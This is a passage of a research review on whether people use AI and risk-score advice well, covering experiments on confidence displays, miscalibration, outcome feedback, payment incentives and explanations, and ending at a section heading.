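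Zhang and colleagues compared confident and unconfident predictions by the same model, whereas Rechkemmer and Yin compared a model that was confident in every prediction with a less confident one. When confidence is always high, it gives people little help in deciding which advice to doubt. The confidence in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment was also often misleading. Some participants saw a model with at least 80% confidence in every prediction get 9 of the first 20 wrong, and others saw one with at most 80% confidence get 19 right. People who learned this had good reason to ignore the confidence afterwards. Rechkemmer and Yin didn't report whether participants followed right advice more than wrong advice, so their results show only how much participants relied on the model.

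### When the confidence is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied miscalibration in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people to choose which of three cities each photograph showed. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

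| Average confidence | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy over first answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (about right) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

People accepted more wrong suggestions when the AI's confidence was too high and rejected more right ones when it was too low. An error of ten percentage points in either direction removed almost half of the benefit. Only 29% of the participants with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised the problem, and most thought the confidence was about right.

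In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during the practice phase. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions from the overconfident AI but also rejected more correct ones, and their results did not significantly improve.

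People came to distrust the AI's answers as well as its confidence, although its accuracy hadn't changed. This looks like general scepticism rather than better error detection, since a participant who knew that the confidence was ten points too high could simply have subtracted ten. The evidence is slightly weaker than it would be from a single experiment, because Li and colleagues compared groups from two separate experiments. The help also combined several kinds of information, whose effects they could not separate.

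The problem extends beyond small statistical models. Li and colleagues note that many AI systems have poorly calibrated confidence and that some large language models give wrong answers with high confidence. Displaying confidence may therefore help users with one system and hurt them with another, and they are unlikely to notice on their own.

### Confidence that takes account of the person

Researchers have recently asked whether developers should adjust a model's confidence to suit its user. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) builds on an argument by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez that even a perfectly rational person may be unable to use a model's confidence well if it is poorly aligned with their own.

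Suppose a model gives 100 defendants a 70% chance of complying, and 70 of them do. A judge considers 50 of these defendants safe, and 45 of those comply. She considers the other 50 dangerous, and 25 of those comply. The model is well calibrated overall, but its 70% is too low for the first group and too high for the second. A developer who knew the judge's views could change the figures to 90% and 50%. The model would then be multicalibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies within each group as well as overall.

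The 2025 experiment tested this idea on 703 people who played an online card game with an AI's help. The researchers controlled how well the AI's confidence fitted the participants' own. People made better decisions when the fit was closer, and adjusting the AI's confidence by multicalibration improved both the fit and the decisions. This is more encouraging than Zhang's result, because the decisions themselves improved. However, the adjustment can add information only if people's views reflect something the model has missed. Researchers can design a game to ensure this, but there is little sign of it in experiments where laypeople read much the same facts about a defendant as the model used.

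People who are still learning how to use a model may also benefit. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that the best decision policy can be learned more efficiently when the AI's confidence and the person's are perfectly aligned. This is a mathematical result, so it doesn't show that laypeople would learn faster in practice.

Both approaches rely on people's confidence providing information that the system's own confidence does not. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) examines a reason this may not hold. When people make decisions in groups, their confidence tends to converge, and it stays similar even when they later decide alone. If people's confidence likewise moves towards an AI's, it will rise and fall with the AI's and become a worse guide to when they should trust their own judgment.

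### General warnings

The Wisconsin Supreme Court expected written cautions to help judges assess a risk score's accuracy. Vaccaro tested part of this idea in her first experiment by showing a third group of 75 workers the COMPAS scores with the court's caution about minority offenders. These workers were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 51.0% for those who saw the scores without the caution, a difference that was not statistically significant. When asked how they had used the scores, none of them mentioned the caution.

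*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) reports a larger test, with 50 past cases and 878 Americans who had served on juries or had other jury experience. The court's warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence, but not their bail decisions, and did not help them identify the defendants who went on to reoffend. The results were much the same when the researchers put the warnings in plain language and added that the predictions had low accuracy.

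Engel and Grgić-Hlača also checked whether their design had hidden an effect of the court's warnings. The warnings still made no difference to bail decisions when participants saw the prediction from the start instead of first deciding without it. Including more defendants who had committed violent crimes did not change the results either. Feedback and payment for correct answers had a small effect, but the statistical evidence for it was weak.

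When the researchers combined feedback and payment with strong graphical warnings, participants became less likely to follow the advice. But this happened when the advice was closer to the truth, so the warnings made their use of it worse.

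## Do outcome feedback and higher stakes help?

In experiments on predicting rearrest, neither telling people how each case turned out nor paying them more for right answers has reliably improved their use of risk scores. Feedback has worked better in other tasks, where the advice was so bad that people could tell after a few cases.

### How feedback made predictions worse

In the Feedback condition of their second experiment, Green and Chen told participants the outcome after each prediction. The table compares these participants with those who saw the model's risk score but got no feedback. It shows how much of the gap in Brier score between unaided participants and the model each group closed.

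| | Pretrial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 46% | 68% |
| Score with feedback | 1% | 33% |

In the pretrial setting, feedback eliminated almost all of the benefit of seeing the risk score. Participants who received feedback averaged a Brier score of 0.751, compared with 0.750 for people who saw only the profiles.

Much of the harm seems to have begun when participants saw the first outcome. On the first pretrial case, before anyone had received feedback, 42.9% of predictions matched the risk score exactly. Over the next 39 cases, that share averaged 26.4% and never rose above 31.4%. Many participants moved to the ends of the scale. Predictions of 0% became 1.8 times as common for defendants and 2.8 times as common for loans. Outcomes are always yes or no, and Green and Chen think many participants began to treat their predictions as yes-or-no answers too.

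If a defendant's risk is really 30%, answering 0% lowers the expected Brier score by 0.09. A participant who did this in a quarter of cases would lower their average score by about 0.023, which is the entire difference between the pretrial groups with and without feedback.

The habit would not lower accuracy scores in an experiment that checks only whether an estimate is above or below 50%. Lin and colleagues used that measure and found that feedback greatly improved unaided predictions of violent rearrest, which had been far too high.

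The racial gap in deviations from the score was also widest among participants who received feedback. On average, they went 1.3 points above the score for Black defendants and 2.8 points below it for white defendants, a difference of 4.1 points, compared with 2.3 for participants shown the plain score. The move to extreme answers may explain part of this. Moving predictions towards 100% for defendants with long records and towards 0% for those with short records would widen any gap between groups whose records differ.

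### How many outcomes it takes to judge a model

In Study 2, a follow-up to their main experiment, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told 100 participants, in five groups of 20, whether the defendant had reoffended after each of the 50 cases. One group saw the cases in the same order as the earlier participants, who had received no feedback. The two groups made very similar predictions, and feedback had no significant effect on how often they changed their answers after seeing the program's advice. The researchers had expected feedback to make people rely more on the advice.

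The other four groups each saw the same cases in a different order. In the first 20 cases, the program's advice was mostly right for one group, mostly wrong for another, mostly lenient for a third and mostly harsh for the fourth. None of these orders significantly changed how often participants revised their answers, either in the first 20 cases or in the last 30.

With 20 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. In Study 3, estimates from groups of the same size had a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. Participants without feedback changed 7.6% of their answers, so the study would probably have missed a true rate of 10% or 11% with feedback. The program's accuracy on the 50 cases also matched the 68% participants had been told about, so by the end the outcomes had only confirmed that figure.

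Even a very attentive person would learn slowly from such outcomes. Suppose someone knows that a program is right either 68% or 60% of the time, but not which. Participants were right about 60% of the time on their own, so choosing between the two figures is close to deciding whether the program is worth following. The person counts the program's correct predictions and picks the figure closer to the share it got right.

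| Outcomes seen | Chance of picking the right figure |
|---|---|
| 25 | 66% |
| 50 | 72% |
| 100 | 80% |
| 400 | 95% |

Over *n* cases, the share of correct predictions has a standard deviation of √(0.68 × 0.32/*n*) = 0.466/√*n* for the better program and 0.490/√*n* for the worse one. To keep the chance of mistaking either program for the other at 5%, the gap of 0.08 must equal 1.645 × (0.466 + 0.490)/√*n*, which requires about 390 cases. Participants in these experiments saw at most 50 and had to keep the tally in their heads.

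Learning which types of defendant a program gets wrong takes even longer. To draw the same distinction for a type that makes up a fifth of cases, a person would need to see nearly 2,000 outcomes.

Showing people a model's overall result may work better than showing them outcomes one at a time. Yin and colleagues gave participants the model's overall result after 20 cases, and this changed how often people followed it. Their groups were also much larger than those in Study 2, so the different findings may be partly because they were more likely to detect an effect.

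### Judging a model by how often it agrees

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, ran three randomised experiments on how people decide whether to rely on a model when they don't learn the outcomes. When participants had no information about the model's performance, their reliance depended on how often it agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. The effect of this agreement changed once they learned how well the model had done overall.

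Agreement can be a reasonable guide. According to *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), if a person is right with probability *a*, an adviser is right with probability *m*, and their errors are independent, they will agree on yes-or-no questions at the rate

*am* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*)

If their errors are independent, a person who is right 95% of the time will agree with a model that is 68% accurate in 66% of cases, and with one that is 60% accurate in 59%. Agreement is then almost as informative about the model's accuracy as the outcomes themselves. If the person is right only 60% of the time, the rates are 53.6% and 52.0%, and a participant would need more than 10,000 cases to tell them apart with 95% reliability.

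So the method suits people who know the answers. It also fails when their errors aren't independent of the model's. In Grgić-Hlača's first study, participants and the program agreed in 72% of cases, compared with the roughly 54% the formula predicts, because they made many of the same mistakes. Someone who judges a model by how often they agree with it will count those shared mistakes in its favor.

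*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) varied how often a model agreed with 493 Mechanical Turk workers who were predicting rearrest. The first 15 cases included ten hard ones, on which two equally accurate models made opposite predictions. The researchers could make the advice match the participant's own answer in nine, five or one of the ten by choosing which model's prediction to show, without making up any predictions. About half the participants also learned the outcome of each case. Everyone then judged 15 new cases without feedback.

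More agreement with the model made participants more confident if they had received no feedback, but it had little effect on how much they relied on the model's advice. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lu and Yin, who looked at agreement in cases where people felt sure. Someone who finds a case hard has little reason to be impressed when a model agrees with them.

Feedback reduced reliance on the model. Among participants whose answers the model had rarely matched, agreement with it in the new cases was 66% with feedback and 76% without. This may have been a sensible response to the feedback, but the feedback covered only ten hard cases, which were unrepresentative. The two models disagreed on all ten, so exactly one was right each time, and the advice was right only about half the time. Over a full range of cases, each model was right 66% of the time.

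### Assistants that were always wrong

People learn from feedback much faster when the advice is consistently bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, and the students got about half of them right. An AI assistant, instructed by the researchers to argue for a particular answer, then advised them on five of the questions. On the first four, it was always right for some students and always wrong for others. On the fifth, it always contradicted the student's own answer.

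In the third experiment, with 420 students, the last question was one that the student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, so anyone who switched to the assistant's answer made a mistake. Some students had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

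| | Assistant right on the first four questions | Assistant wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who received feedback followed an assistant with a bad record far less often than one with a good record. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. Two earlier experiments had the same pattern on questions that students felt unsure about. With feedback, 95% of students adopted the answer of an assistant that had always been right, and 61% adopted the answer of one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

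These results fit the calculation about noisy outcomes. A program that is right 68% of the time has only about a 1% chance of getting four predictions in a row wrong, so four straight errors are strong evidence of a problem. The outcomes of a reasonably sound risk score rarely provide such clear evidence.

The students also learned how reliable the assistant had been overall, but not when to doubt it. With feedback, 67% of those who had conversed with a previously reliable assistant let it persuade them to abandon a correct answer, compared with 38% without feedback. Favorable feedback about an adviser can make people more likely to follow the adviser's wrong advice.

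Without feedback, students could sometimes recognise a bad argument. On the first four questions, when the assistant disagreed with them in conversation, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But resisting some false arguments didn't make them more sceptical on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. When the assistant gave only one-line hints, students were no more likely to reject wrong answers than right ones, adopting 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. A risk score is more like the hint than the conversation because it comes with no argument to check.

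Confidence was also a poor substitute for feedback, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who judged an adviser by how often it agreed with their confident answers, as Lu and Yin's participants did, would often be judging it against a wrong answer.

### Paying people to be right

Jones's participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so perhaps they had too little reason to be careful. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested this possibility for predictions of reoffending in Study 3. They compared their original participants, who received a flat fee, with five new groups of 20 under different payment schemes:

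- **Accuracy:** participants gained £0.20 for each right answer and lost £0.20 for each wrong one.
- **Avoiding false alarms:** a right answer still earned £0.20, but wrongly predicting a new crime cost £0.50 and missing a reoffender cost £0.10.
- **Avoiding missed reoffenders:** the two penalties were the other way round.
- **Following, weak incentive:** participants earned £0.10 whenever they agreed with the program. Departing from its advice earned £0.50 if they were right and cost £0.20 if they were wrong.
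- **Following, strong incentive:** agreement again earned £0.10, but a correct departure earned only £0.20 and a wrong one cost £0.50.

| Payment | Change in the share of answers revised after the advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | (7.6% revised) | 61.6% |
| Accuracy | −0.2 points | 59.6% |
| Avoiding false alarms | −1.6 points | 61.1% |
| Avoiding missed reoffenders | +1.0 point | 58.4% |
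| Following, weak incentive | +6.2 points | 61.3% |
| Following, strong incentive | +7.9 points | 64.5% |

Only the payments for following the advice significantly changed how often participants revised their answers. Pay for accuracy had no significant effect, although copying the program would have earned a participant £3.60 over 50 cases, compared with £2 for being right 60% of the time. Participants knew how accurate the program was, but without feedback they could not tell that they were less accurate.

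People also don't seem to have worked out the best response to being paid to follow the program's advice. Departing from the advice paid better if the program's chance of being wrong was above 43% under the weak incentive, or above 86% under the strong one. Yet the two groups revised their answers at similar rates. Accuracy was highest with the strong incentive, but with only 20 people, the 2.9-point gain could be chance. Even with that gain, they were less accurate than the program, which was right 68% of the time. Paying people to agree with the program also defeats the purpose of having them check it for errors.

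The unequal penalties changed what participants predicted before seeing any advice, but not how they used the program. Participants predicted a new crime 6.8 percentage points less often when false alarms were penalized more heavily, and 10.9 points more often when missed reoffenders were.

Fogliato and colleagues found no such shift in their 2022 experiment. In the final 15 cases, some participants earned $0.36 for correctly predicting a rearrest and $0.18 for correctly predicting none, others earned the reverse, and a third group earned $0.27 for either. Participants initially predicted rearrest in 57% to 59% of cases in all three groups, and their reliance on the model didn't change. Afterwards, 90% could state the rewards correctly, so misunderstanding the rule doesn't explain the result.

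Grgić-Hlača's penalties may have had an effect when Fogliato's unequal rewards didn't because people are often more sensitive to losses than to equal gains. Grgić-Hlača's participants could lose money on a wrong answer, while Fogliato's could only earn less for a right one. The size of the incentives doesn't explain the difference, because the thresholds they created were similar. To earn the most, participants should have predicted rearrest when the risk was above 33% or 67% in Fogliato's experiment, and above 30% or 70% in Grgić-Hlača's, depending on the condition.

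### When people may say "I don't know"

Most of these experiments require participants to answer, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let participants decline in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They chose questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the language model that supplied the advice nearly always got these wrong.

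Study 4, with 853 people, most closely resembles a risk assessment because the advice appeared whether or not participants wanted it. On each of six questions, half the participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer.

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No advice, no stakes | 35% | 27% |
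| No advice, stakes | 39% | 27% |
| Advice, no stakes | 1% | 7% |
| Advice, stakes | 7% | 14% |

Stakes doubled the share of correct answers among people who saw the advice, but these people still did much worse than those who saw no advice. With these averages, a participant with advice would lose about 39 cents over the six questions, and a participant without it would lose about 4 cents. Anyone could have avoided all losses by declining every time.

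When participants had to request the advice, stakes also made them request it less often. In Study 3, where they were reminded of the payments before every question, they requested it for an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3 without stakes. Stakes raised the share of questions that people with access to advice declined to answer from 2% to 8%. That share barely changed in Study 2, where participants read about the payments only at the start.

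These results are more encouraging than Grgić-Hlača's, but the tasks are very different. Thinking harder can help someone who has seen the film remember the uniform, but it can't help anyone remember whether a stranger will be rearrested. And because the advice in these experiments was almost always wrong, anything that made people follow it less was likely to improve their accuracy. There was too little correct advice to show whether higher stakes help people tell right advice from wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested what happens when the advice is usually correct.

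### How far small payments resemble real stakes

Researchers know little about how their payments affect participants. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers on online workers making decisions with AI. Of these, 52 mentioned bonuses, usually without explaining how the researchers had chosen the amount. Only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected the results, and the few that deliberately varied payments had mixed findings. Rewards affected over-reliance in one study, while in another the amount at stake did not affect people's trust in a model, at least over a limited range.

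Many researchers offer bonuses to make a laboratory task feel more like a real decision. Kaur and colleagues question whether bonuses and penalties create higher stakes. They recommend that researchers state what a payment is meant to achieve and report how they designed it.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that their payments set an upper limit on what incentives could do in court. They reason that a judge never earns or loses money on the spot for a single prediction, so if direct payment doesn't increase the use of advice, subtler rewards such as reputation or promotion won't either. This argument is only partly convincing, because the payments were more immediate than anything a judge faces but also far smaller. A participant risked at most 50 pence on each answer, while a judge's mistake can keep a harmless person in jail or free someone who goes on to hurt others, and the judge may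 lose an election over it.

Real stakes may also be uneven, because the public hears about a released defendant who commits a crime but seldom about a detained one who would not have. The payment scheme in Study 3 that most resembles this pressure penalized missed reoffenders heavily. Participants under that scheme missed fewer reoffenders than those paid a flat fee (33.5% compared with 42.3%), but their false positive rate was higher (49.0% compared with 34.8%).

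## Do explanations help?

An explanation describes why a model produced a particular score, whereas accuracy figures and feedback show how often the model is right. Explanations are meant to help people notice bad reasons and override the scores based on them. In most experiments, explanations have changed how much people follow a model, or which predictions they override, but have not made people better at telling right advice from wrong.

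### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose a lender's model starts every applicant at a 10% risk of default. It adds 10 percentage points each for an income below $50,000, a five-year loan instead of a three-year one, and a poor credit score. An applicant who earns $40,000, has good credit and wants a five-year loan scores 30%.

This model is simple enough that the lender can explain it by showing the formula. Anyone can then calculate any applicant's score.

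For a more complex model, the lender can list feature contributions, which show how much each fact raised or lowered this applicant's score relative to the average. If half of past applicants had low incomes, 30% wanted five-year loans and 20% had poor credit, the average score is 20%. This applicant's income adds 5 points, the length of the loan adds 7 and the credit score subtracts 2, for a total of 30%. SHAP is a widely used method for calculating such contributions.

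A counterfactual describes a change that would alter the result, such as "with an income of $50,000, the score would be 20%". The two methods can give different impressions of how much a factor matters. In this example, income contributes only 5 points, but raising it to $50,000 would lower the score by 10, because the contribution is measured from an average that already includes many people with low incomes.

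### Explaining a risk score

In the Explanation condition of their second experiment, Green and Chen showed participants the main facts behind each risk score, a basic form of feature contributions. In this condition, 174 participants assessed defendants and 123 assessed loan applicants. Green and Chen listed a fact if it changed the log odds by at least 0.1, enough to move a risk of 30% to about 32% or 28%. They thought the lists might also discourage participants from double counting facts that the score already included.

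Participants who saw the lists did not predict significantly better than those who saw the plain score. When the model was more accurate, they relied on it more for loans but less for defendants. Participants who saw the plain score also relied on it less for defendants, so the lists may not have caused this. The racial gap in how participants deviated from the score also remained, which is the pattern that double counting would produce.

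Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, tested fuller explanations on 559 Mechanical Turk workers. Each rated the risk of 30 Broward County defendants from 0 to 10. The model used six facts about each defendant and had an AUC of 0.68. Some participants saw how much each fact raised or lowered the model's score (its SHAP contribution), either for every fact or only for the most important one in each direction. Others saw counterfactuals, which were three altered profiles of the defendant that would have moved the score into or out of the high-risk range (above 5). One type of counterfactual could change any of the six facts, and the other could change only age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge.

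The table shows how much of the gap in Brier score between unaided participants and the model each group closed.

| What participants saw | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Score only | 56% |
| Score and full list of contributions | 54% |
| Score and most important contributions | 47% |
| Score and counterfactuals, any fact changed | 45% |
| Score and counterfactuals, only three facts changed | 38% |

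No explanation significantly improved on the plain score, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that different explanations helped with different aims. Only participants who saw the full list of contributions rated the model as fairer when its false positive rates for Black and white defendants were closer together. Only those who saw the more varied counterfactuals rated it as more accurate when it had done better on their cases. Each finding is one significant result out of five tests at the 5% level, so neither is strong evidence. It is also unclear how counterfactuals could help people judge a model's accuracy when they don't know the outcomes.

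The varied counterfactuals also improved predictions in cases where the model gave a false positive or a false negative. But participants who saw them did no better overall than those who saw the plain score, so any gain on the wrong scores must have been offset by worse predictions on the right ones. We would expect this if the counterfactuals simply made people more sceptical of the scores, rather than better at telling which were wrong.

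Reliance on the model rose with its accuracy in all five groups. This differs from Green and Chen's results, but explanations can't be the reason, because it also happened in the group without them. The racial difference was also the opposite of Green and Chen's. Relative to the model's scores, participants gave lower predictions for Black defendants than for white defendants, by 0.15 points with the plain score and 0.59 with the varied counterfactuals. Some participants wrote that they expected algorithms to be racist and had adjusted for this.

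Participants' comments suggest why counterfactuals were hard to use. One participant objected that counterfactuals revealed "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why". Another lowered predictions for defendants close to the age at which the score would have dropped, although the score already accounted for their age.

### Whether knowing the subject helps

People may need some knowledge of a subject before they can judge a model's reasons. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared a task on a more familiar subject with one on a less familiar subject. They asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people to predict whether an area of forest was mainly spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

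For each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction, saw the model's, and then answered again. Some also saw one of four kinds of explanation: a ranking of the facts by overall importance, how much each fact contributed to the prediction in that case, similar past cases, or a counterfactual. Wang and Yin checked whether each kind helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it more when it was right than when it was wrong.

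According to the abstract of *Are Explanations Helpful?*, many of the explanations achieved none of these aims when people knew little about the subject. For reoffending, feature contributions achieved more of the aims than other kinds of explanation, while counterfactuals did not seem to help people match their trust to the model's reliability. These results give some support to the idea that knowledge of the subject affects whether explanations help. But participants only said they felt more knowledgeable about reoffending, and laypeople's predictions of it are not very accurate. The tasks also differed in other ways that could explain the results.

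Interactive explanations don't seem to help people catch a model's errors any better than static ones. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) compared the two on two sets of criminal records and on a task about people's occupations. Interactive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce agreement with wrong predictions on any of the three. On both sets of criminal records, however, participants were more likely to find the model's help useful when the explanations were interactive. Users' opinions of an explanation are therefore a poor measure of whether it improves their decisions.

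### When people can read the whole model

Most wrong risk scores in these experiments came from luck, which no explanation could have revealed. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) instead used a model with a fault that laypeople had a fair chance of noticing. Across four experiments, 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

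All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The researchers varied whether the model used two or eight of the facts, and whether participants could see its formula. The formula added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms.

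In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw the two-fact formula best guessed what the model would predict, so they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than other participants did, though everyone would have done better on average by copying its predictions. On the three-bathroom apartment, participants who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who didn't (*p* = 0.003).

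The researchers had invented that apartment, so it had no true price. They also included a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overvalued too. Participants who could see the formula estimated this apartment's price less accurately than those who couldn't, and people who had no model were more accurate than both groups. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave similar results.

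Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the cause is information overload, since people who are busy reading a formula may not notice that the apartment is odd. Anchoring could also have contributed, because participants first guessed the model's prediction and could still see that guess when they gave their own estimate. Those who could see the formula knew it would produce a high price, while the others guessed lower because they seem to have expected the model to allow for the strange layout.

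In a third experiment, 999 people estimated all the prices before learning about the model. Seeing the model's formula then made no significant difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. This result fits either explanation, because participants had already studied each apartment without distraction and had their own estimates in front of them instead of a guess about the model.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step. Participants who could see the formula still corrected the model less on two unusual apartments, so anchoring on those guesses can't fully explain this. Half of the participants also saw a message in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and they corrected the model more than the others. Among those who saw the message, seeing the formula made no significant difference on either apartment (*p* = 0.996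 and *p* = 0.10).

This supports the overload account but doesn't prove it. The message also included a request to consider the unusual layout, which is close to telling people to depart from the model's price. That request might have reduced the difference between the groups whatever had caused it. The experiment is stronger evidence that the warning works than of why the formula did harm.

Unlike the general warnings that failed in the Loomis experiments, this warning appeared only where it was needed. Someone would have to identify those cases first, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to do it. That model might flag a 19-year-old defendant with 40 prior convictions, but it would probably miss a clerk's typing error that turned one arrest into three.

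The readable formula did help the researchers themselves. They saw that it assigned a large value to bathrooms, worked out where it would fail, and designed the unusual apartments accordingly. Readable models may therefore be more useful to people who test a model before anyone uses it than to people who judge one case after another.

### When the reasons look biased

People may also use explanations to look for discrimination. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, eight of which were right. The six wrong ones followed gender stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

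The researchers trained two models that agreed on all 14 biographies but relied on different words. One group of participants saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research" and "students". Another saw words associated with gender, such as "she" and "husband". A third saw no explanation.

Participants who saw the gendered words considered the model less fair and overrode it more often than those who saw job-related words. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary, puts the difference in override rates at 4.5 percentage points. But the extra overrides were no more accurate. Neither explanation improved overall accuracy or made participants more likely to override wrong recommendations than right ones.

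The explanations did change who was affected by the mistakes. Participants who saw gendered words were more likely to override recommendations that matched stereotypes, for example by labelling more women as professors, whether or not this was correct. This narrowed the gap in error rates between men and women. Job-related words widened the gap because they made the stereotyped recommendations look reasonable.

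Participants in this experiment could recognise a bad reason but not a wrong answer. Gendered words are a poor basis for guessing someone's job, but the model that used them gave the same 14 answers as the model that didn't. The opposite mistake, trusting a biased model because the facts it uses look relevant, is more worrying for oversight. People who check only for suspicious reasons will miss that model's errors.

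Daish and colleagues found that a display of supposed bias also reduced unequal treatment in parole decisions. Fairer results are still worth having, but a court that gets them should not assume that its staff have become better at finding errors.

### Showing the parts of the advice

Much of this research used small models, but a preregistered 2026 experiment found a similar pattern with a large language model. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people whether used-car prices in German listings were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers chose listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time, using car experts' judgments as the standard.

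GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. All participants saw the combined verdict. Some also saw the two separate verdicts, and some saw written explanations. The table is calculated from the published results.

| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Difference | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
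| Combined verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts added | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 points | 63.1% |
| Explanation added | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 points | 63.9% |
| Both added | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

Participants accepted right advice more often than wrong advice in every condition, so they detected some errors. But the extra information hardly changed that difference. It mostly made people accept more advice of both kinds, which improved their accuracy because most of the advice was right. Even with all the information, they were less accurate than the advice alone. An earlier experiment, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), also found that people had some ability to tell when an AI was right, and that explanations did not significantly affect this ability.

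Seeing the separate verdicts changed participants' decisions when the verdicts agreed, but not when they disagreed. Seeing them agree raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but it also reduced overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Agreement was no reason for extra trust, because the researchers had made the combined advice equally accurate either way. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

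Mishra and colleagues suggest that the extra information did not help people detect errors because it described how the system reached its advice and added no evidence about the car. Explanations can raise trust even when they contain no information about the system. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which such explanations produced about as much trust as real ones.

### When an explanation could reveal an error

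Readers can find an error through an explanation only if they know something that contradicts it. Suppose the loan applicant earns $60,000, but someone entered $40,000. A loan officer who has seen the payslip may not suspect anything if she sees only a score of 30%. If the explanation lists low income as a reason, she can recognise the mistake and see from the counterfactual that the correct score is 20%. If she hasn't seen the payslip, the same explanation will look sensible and may make her trust the wrong score more.

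Readers can also use what they know about how the world works. Anyone who has lived in an apartment can question a formula that adds $700,000 for two spare bathrooms. In Ibrahim's experiment, one participant thought the model was "off base" because a defendant would have received a lower score with more juvenile charges. That is a good reason to look more closely, but it doesn't establish that the score was wrong, because the counterfactuals could change several facts at once and another change may have lowered the score.

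Fok and Weld similarly argue that explanations rarely help people outperform a model because they rarely let people check its answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) makes this idea measurable in terms of how much an explanation adds to what people can already do without it. In its reanalysis of two earlier experiments, the amount varied greatly between tasks. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions in the experiment on deceptive reviews, though people may simply have followed the model more often, and it was more accurate than they were. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack.

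Experiments on risk scores have given participants little information that could contradict an explanation. Participants in Green and Chen's pretrial experiment and in Ibrahim's saw profiles containing the facts the model used, plus race and gender. If a record was wrong, the same error was in both the profile and the model's input. Neither experiment can therefore show whether a court officer with the original file would catch a mistyped number of arrests more often with a list of reasons than with only a score.

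## Does changing the order or structure of the advice help?

Researchers can change who answers first, when the risk score appears, and how many people or models take part, rather than telling people more about the model. Some of these changes have made predictions more accurate, but there is little evidence that any of them helps laypeople recognise a wrong score.

### Predicting before seeing the score

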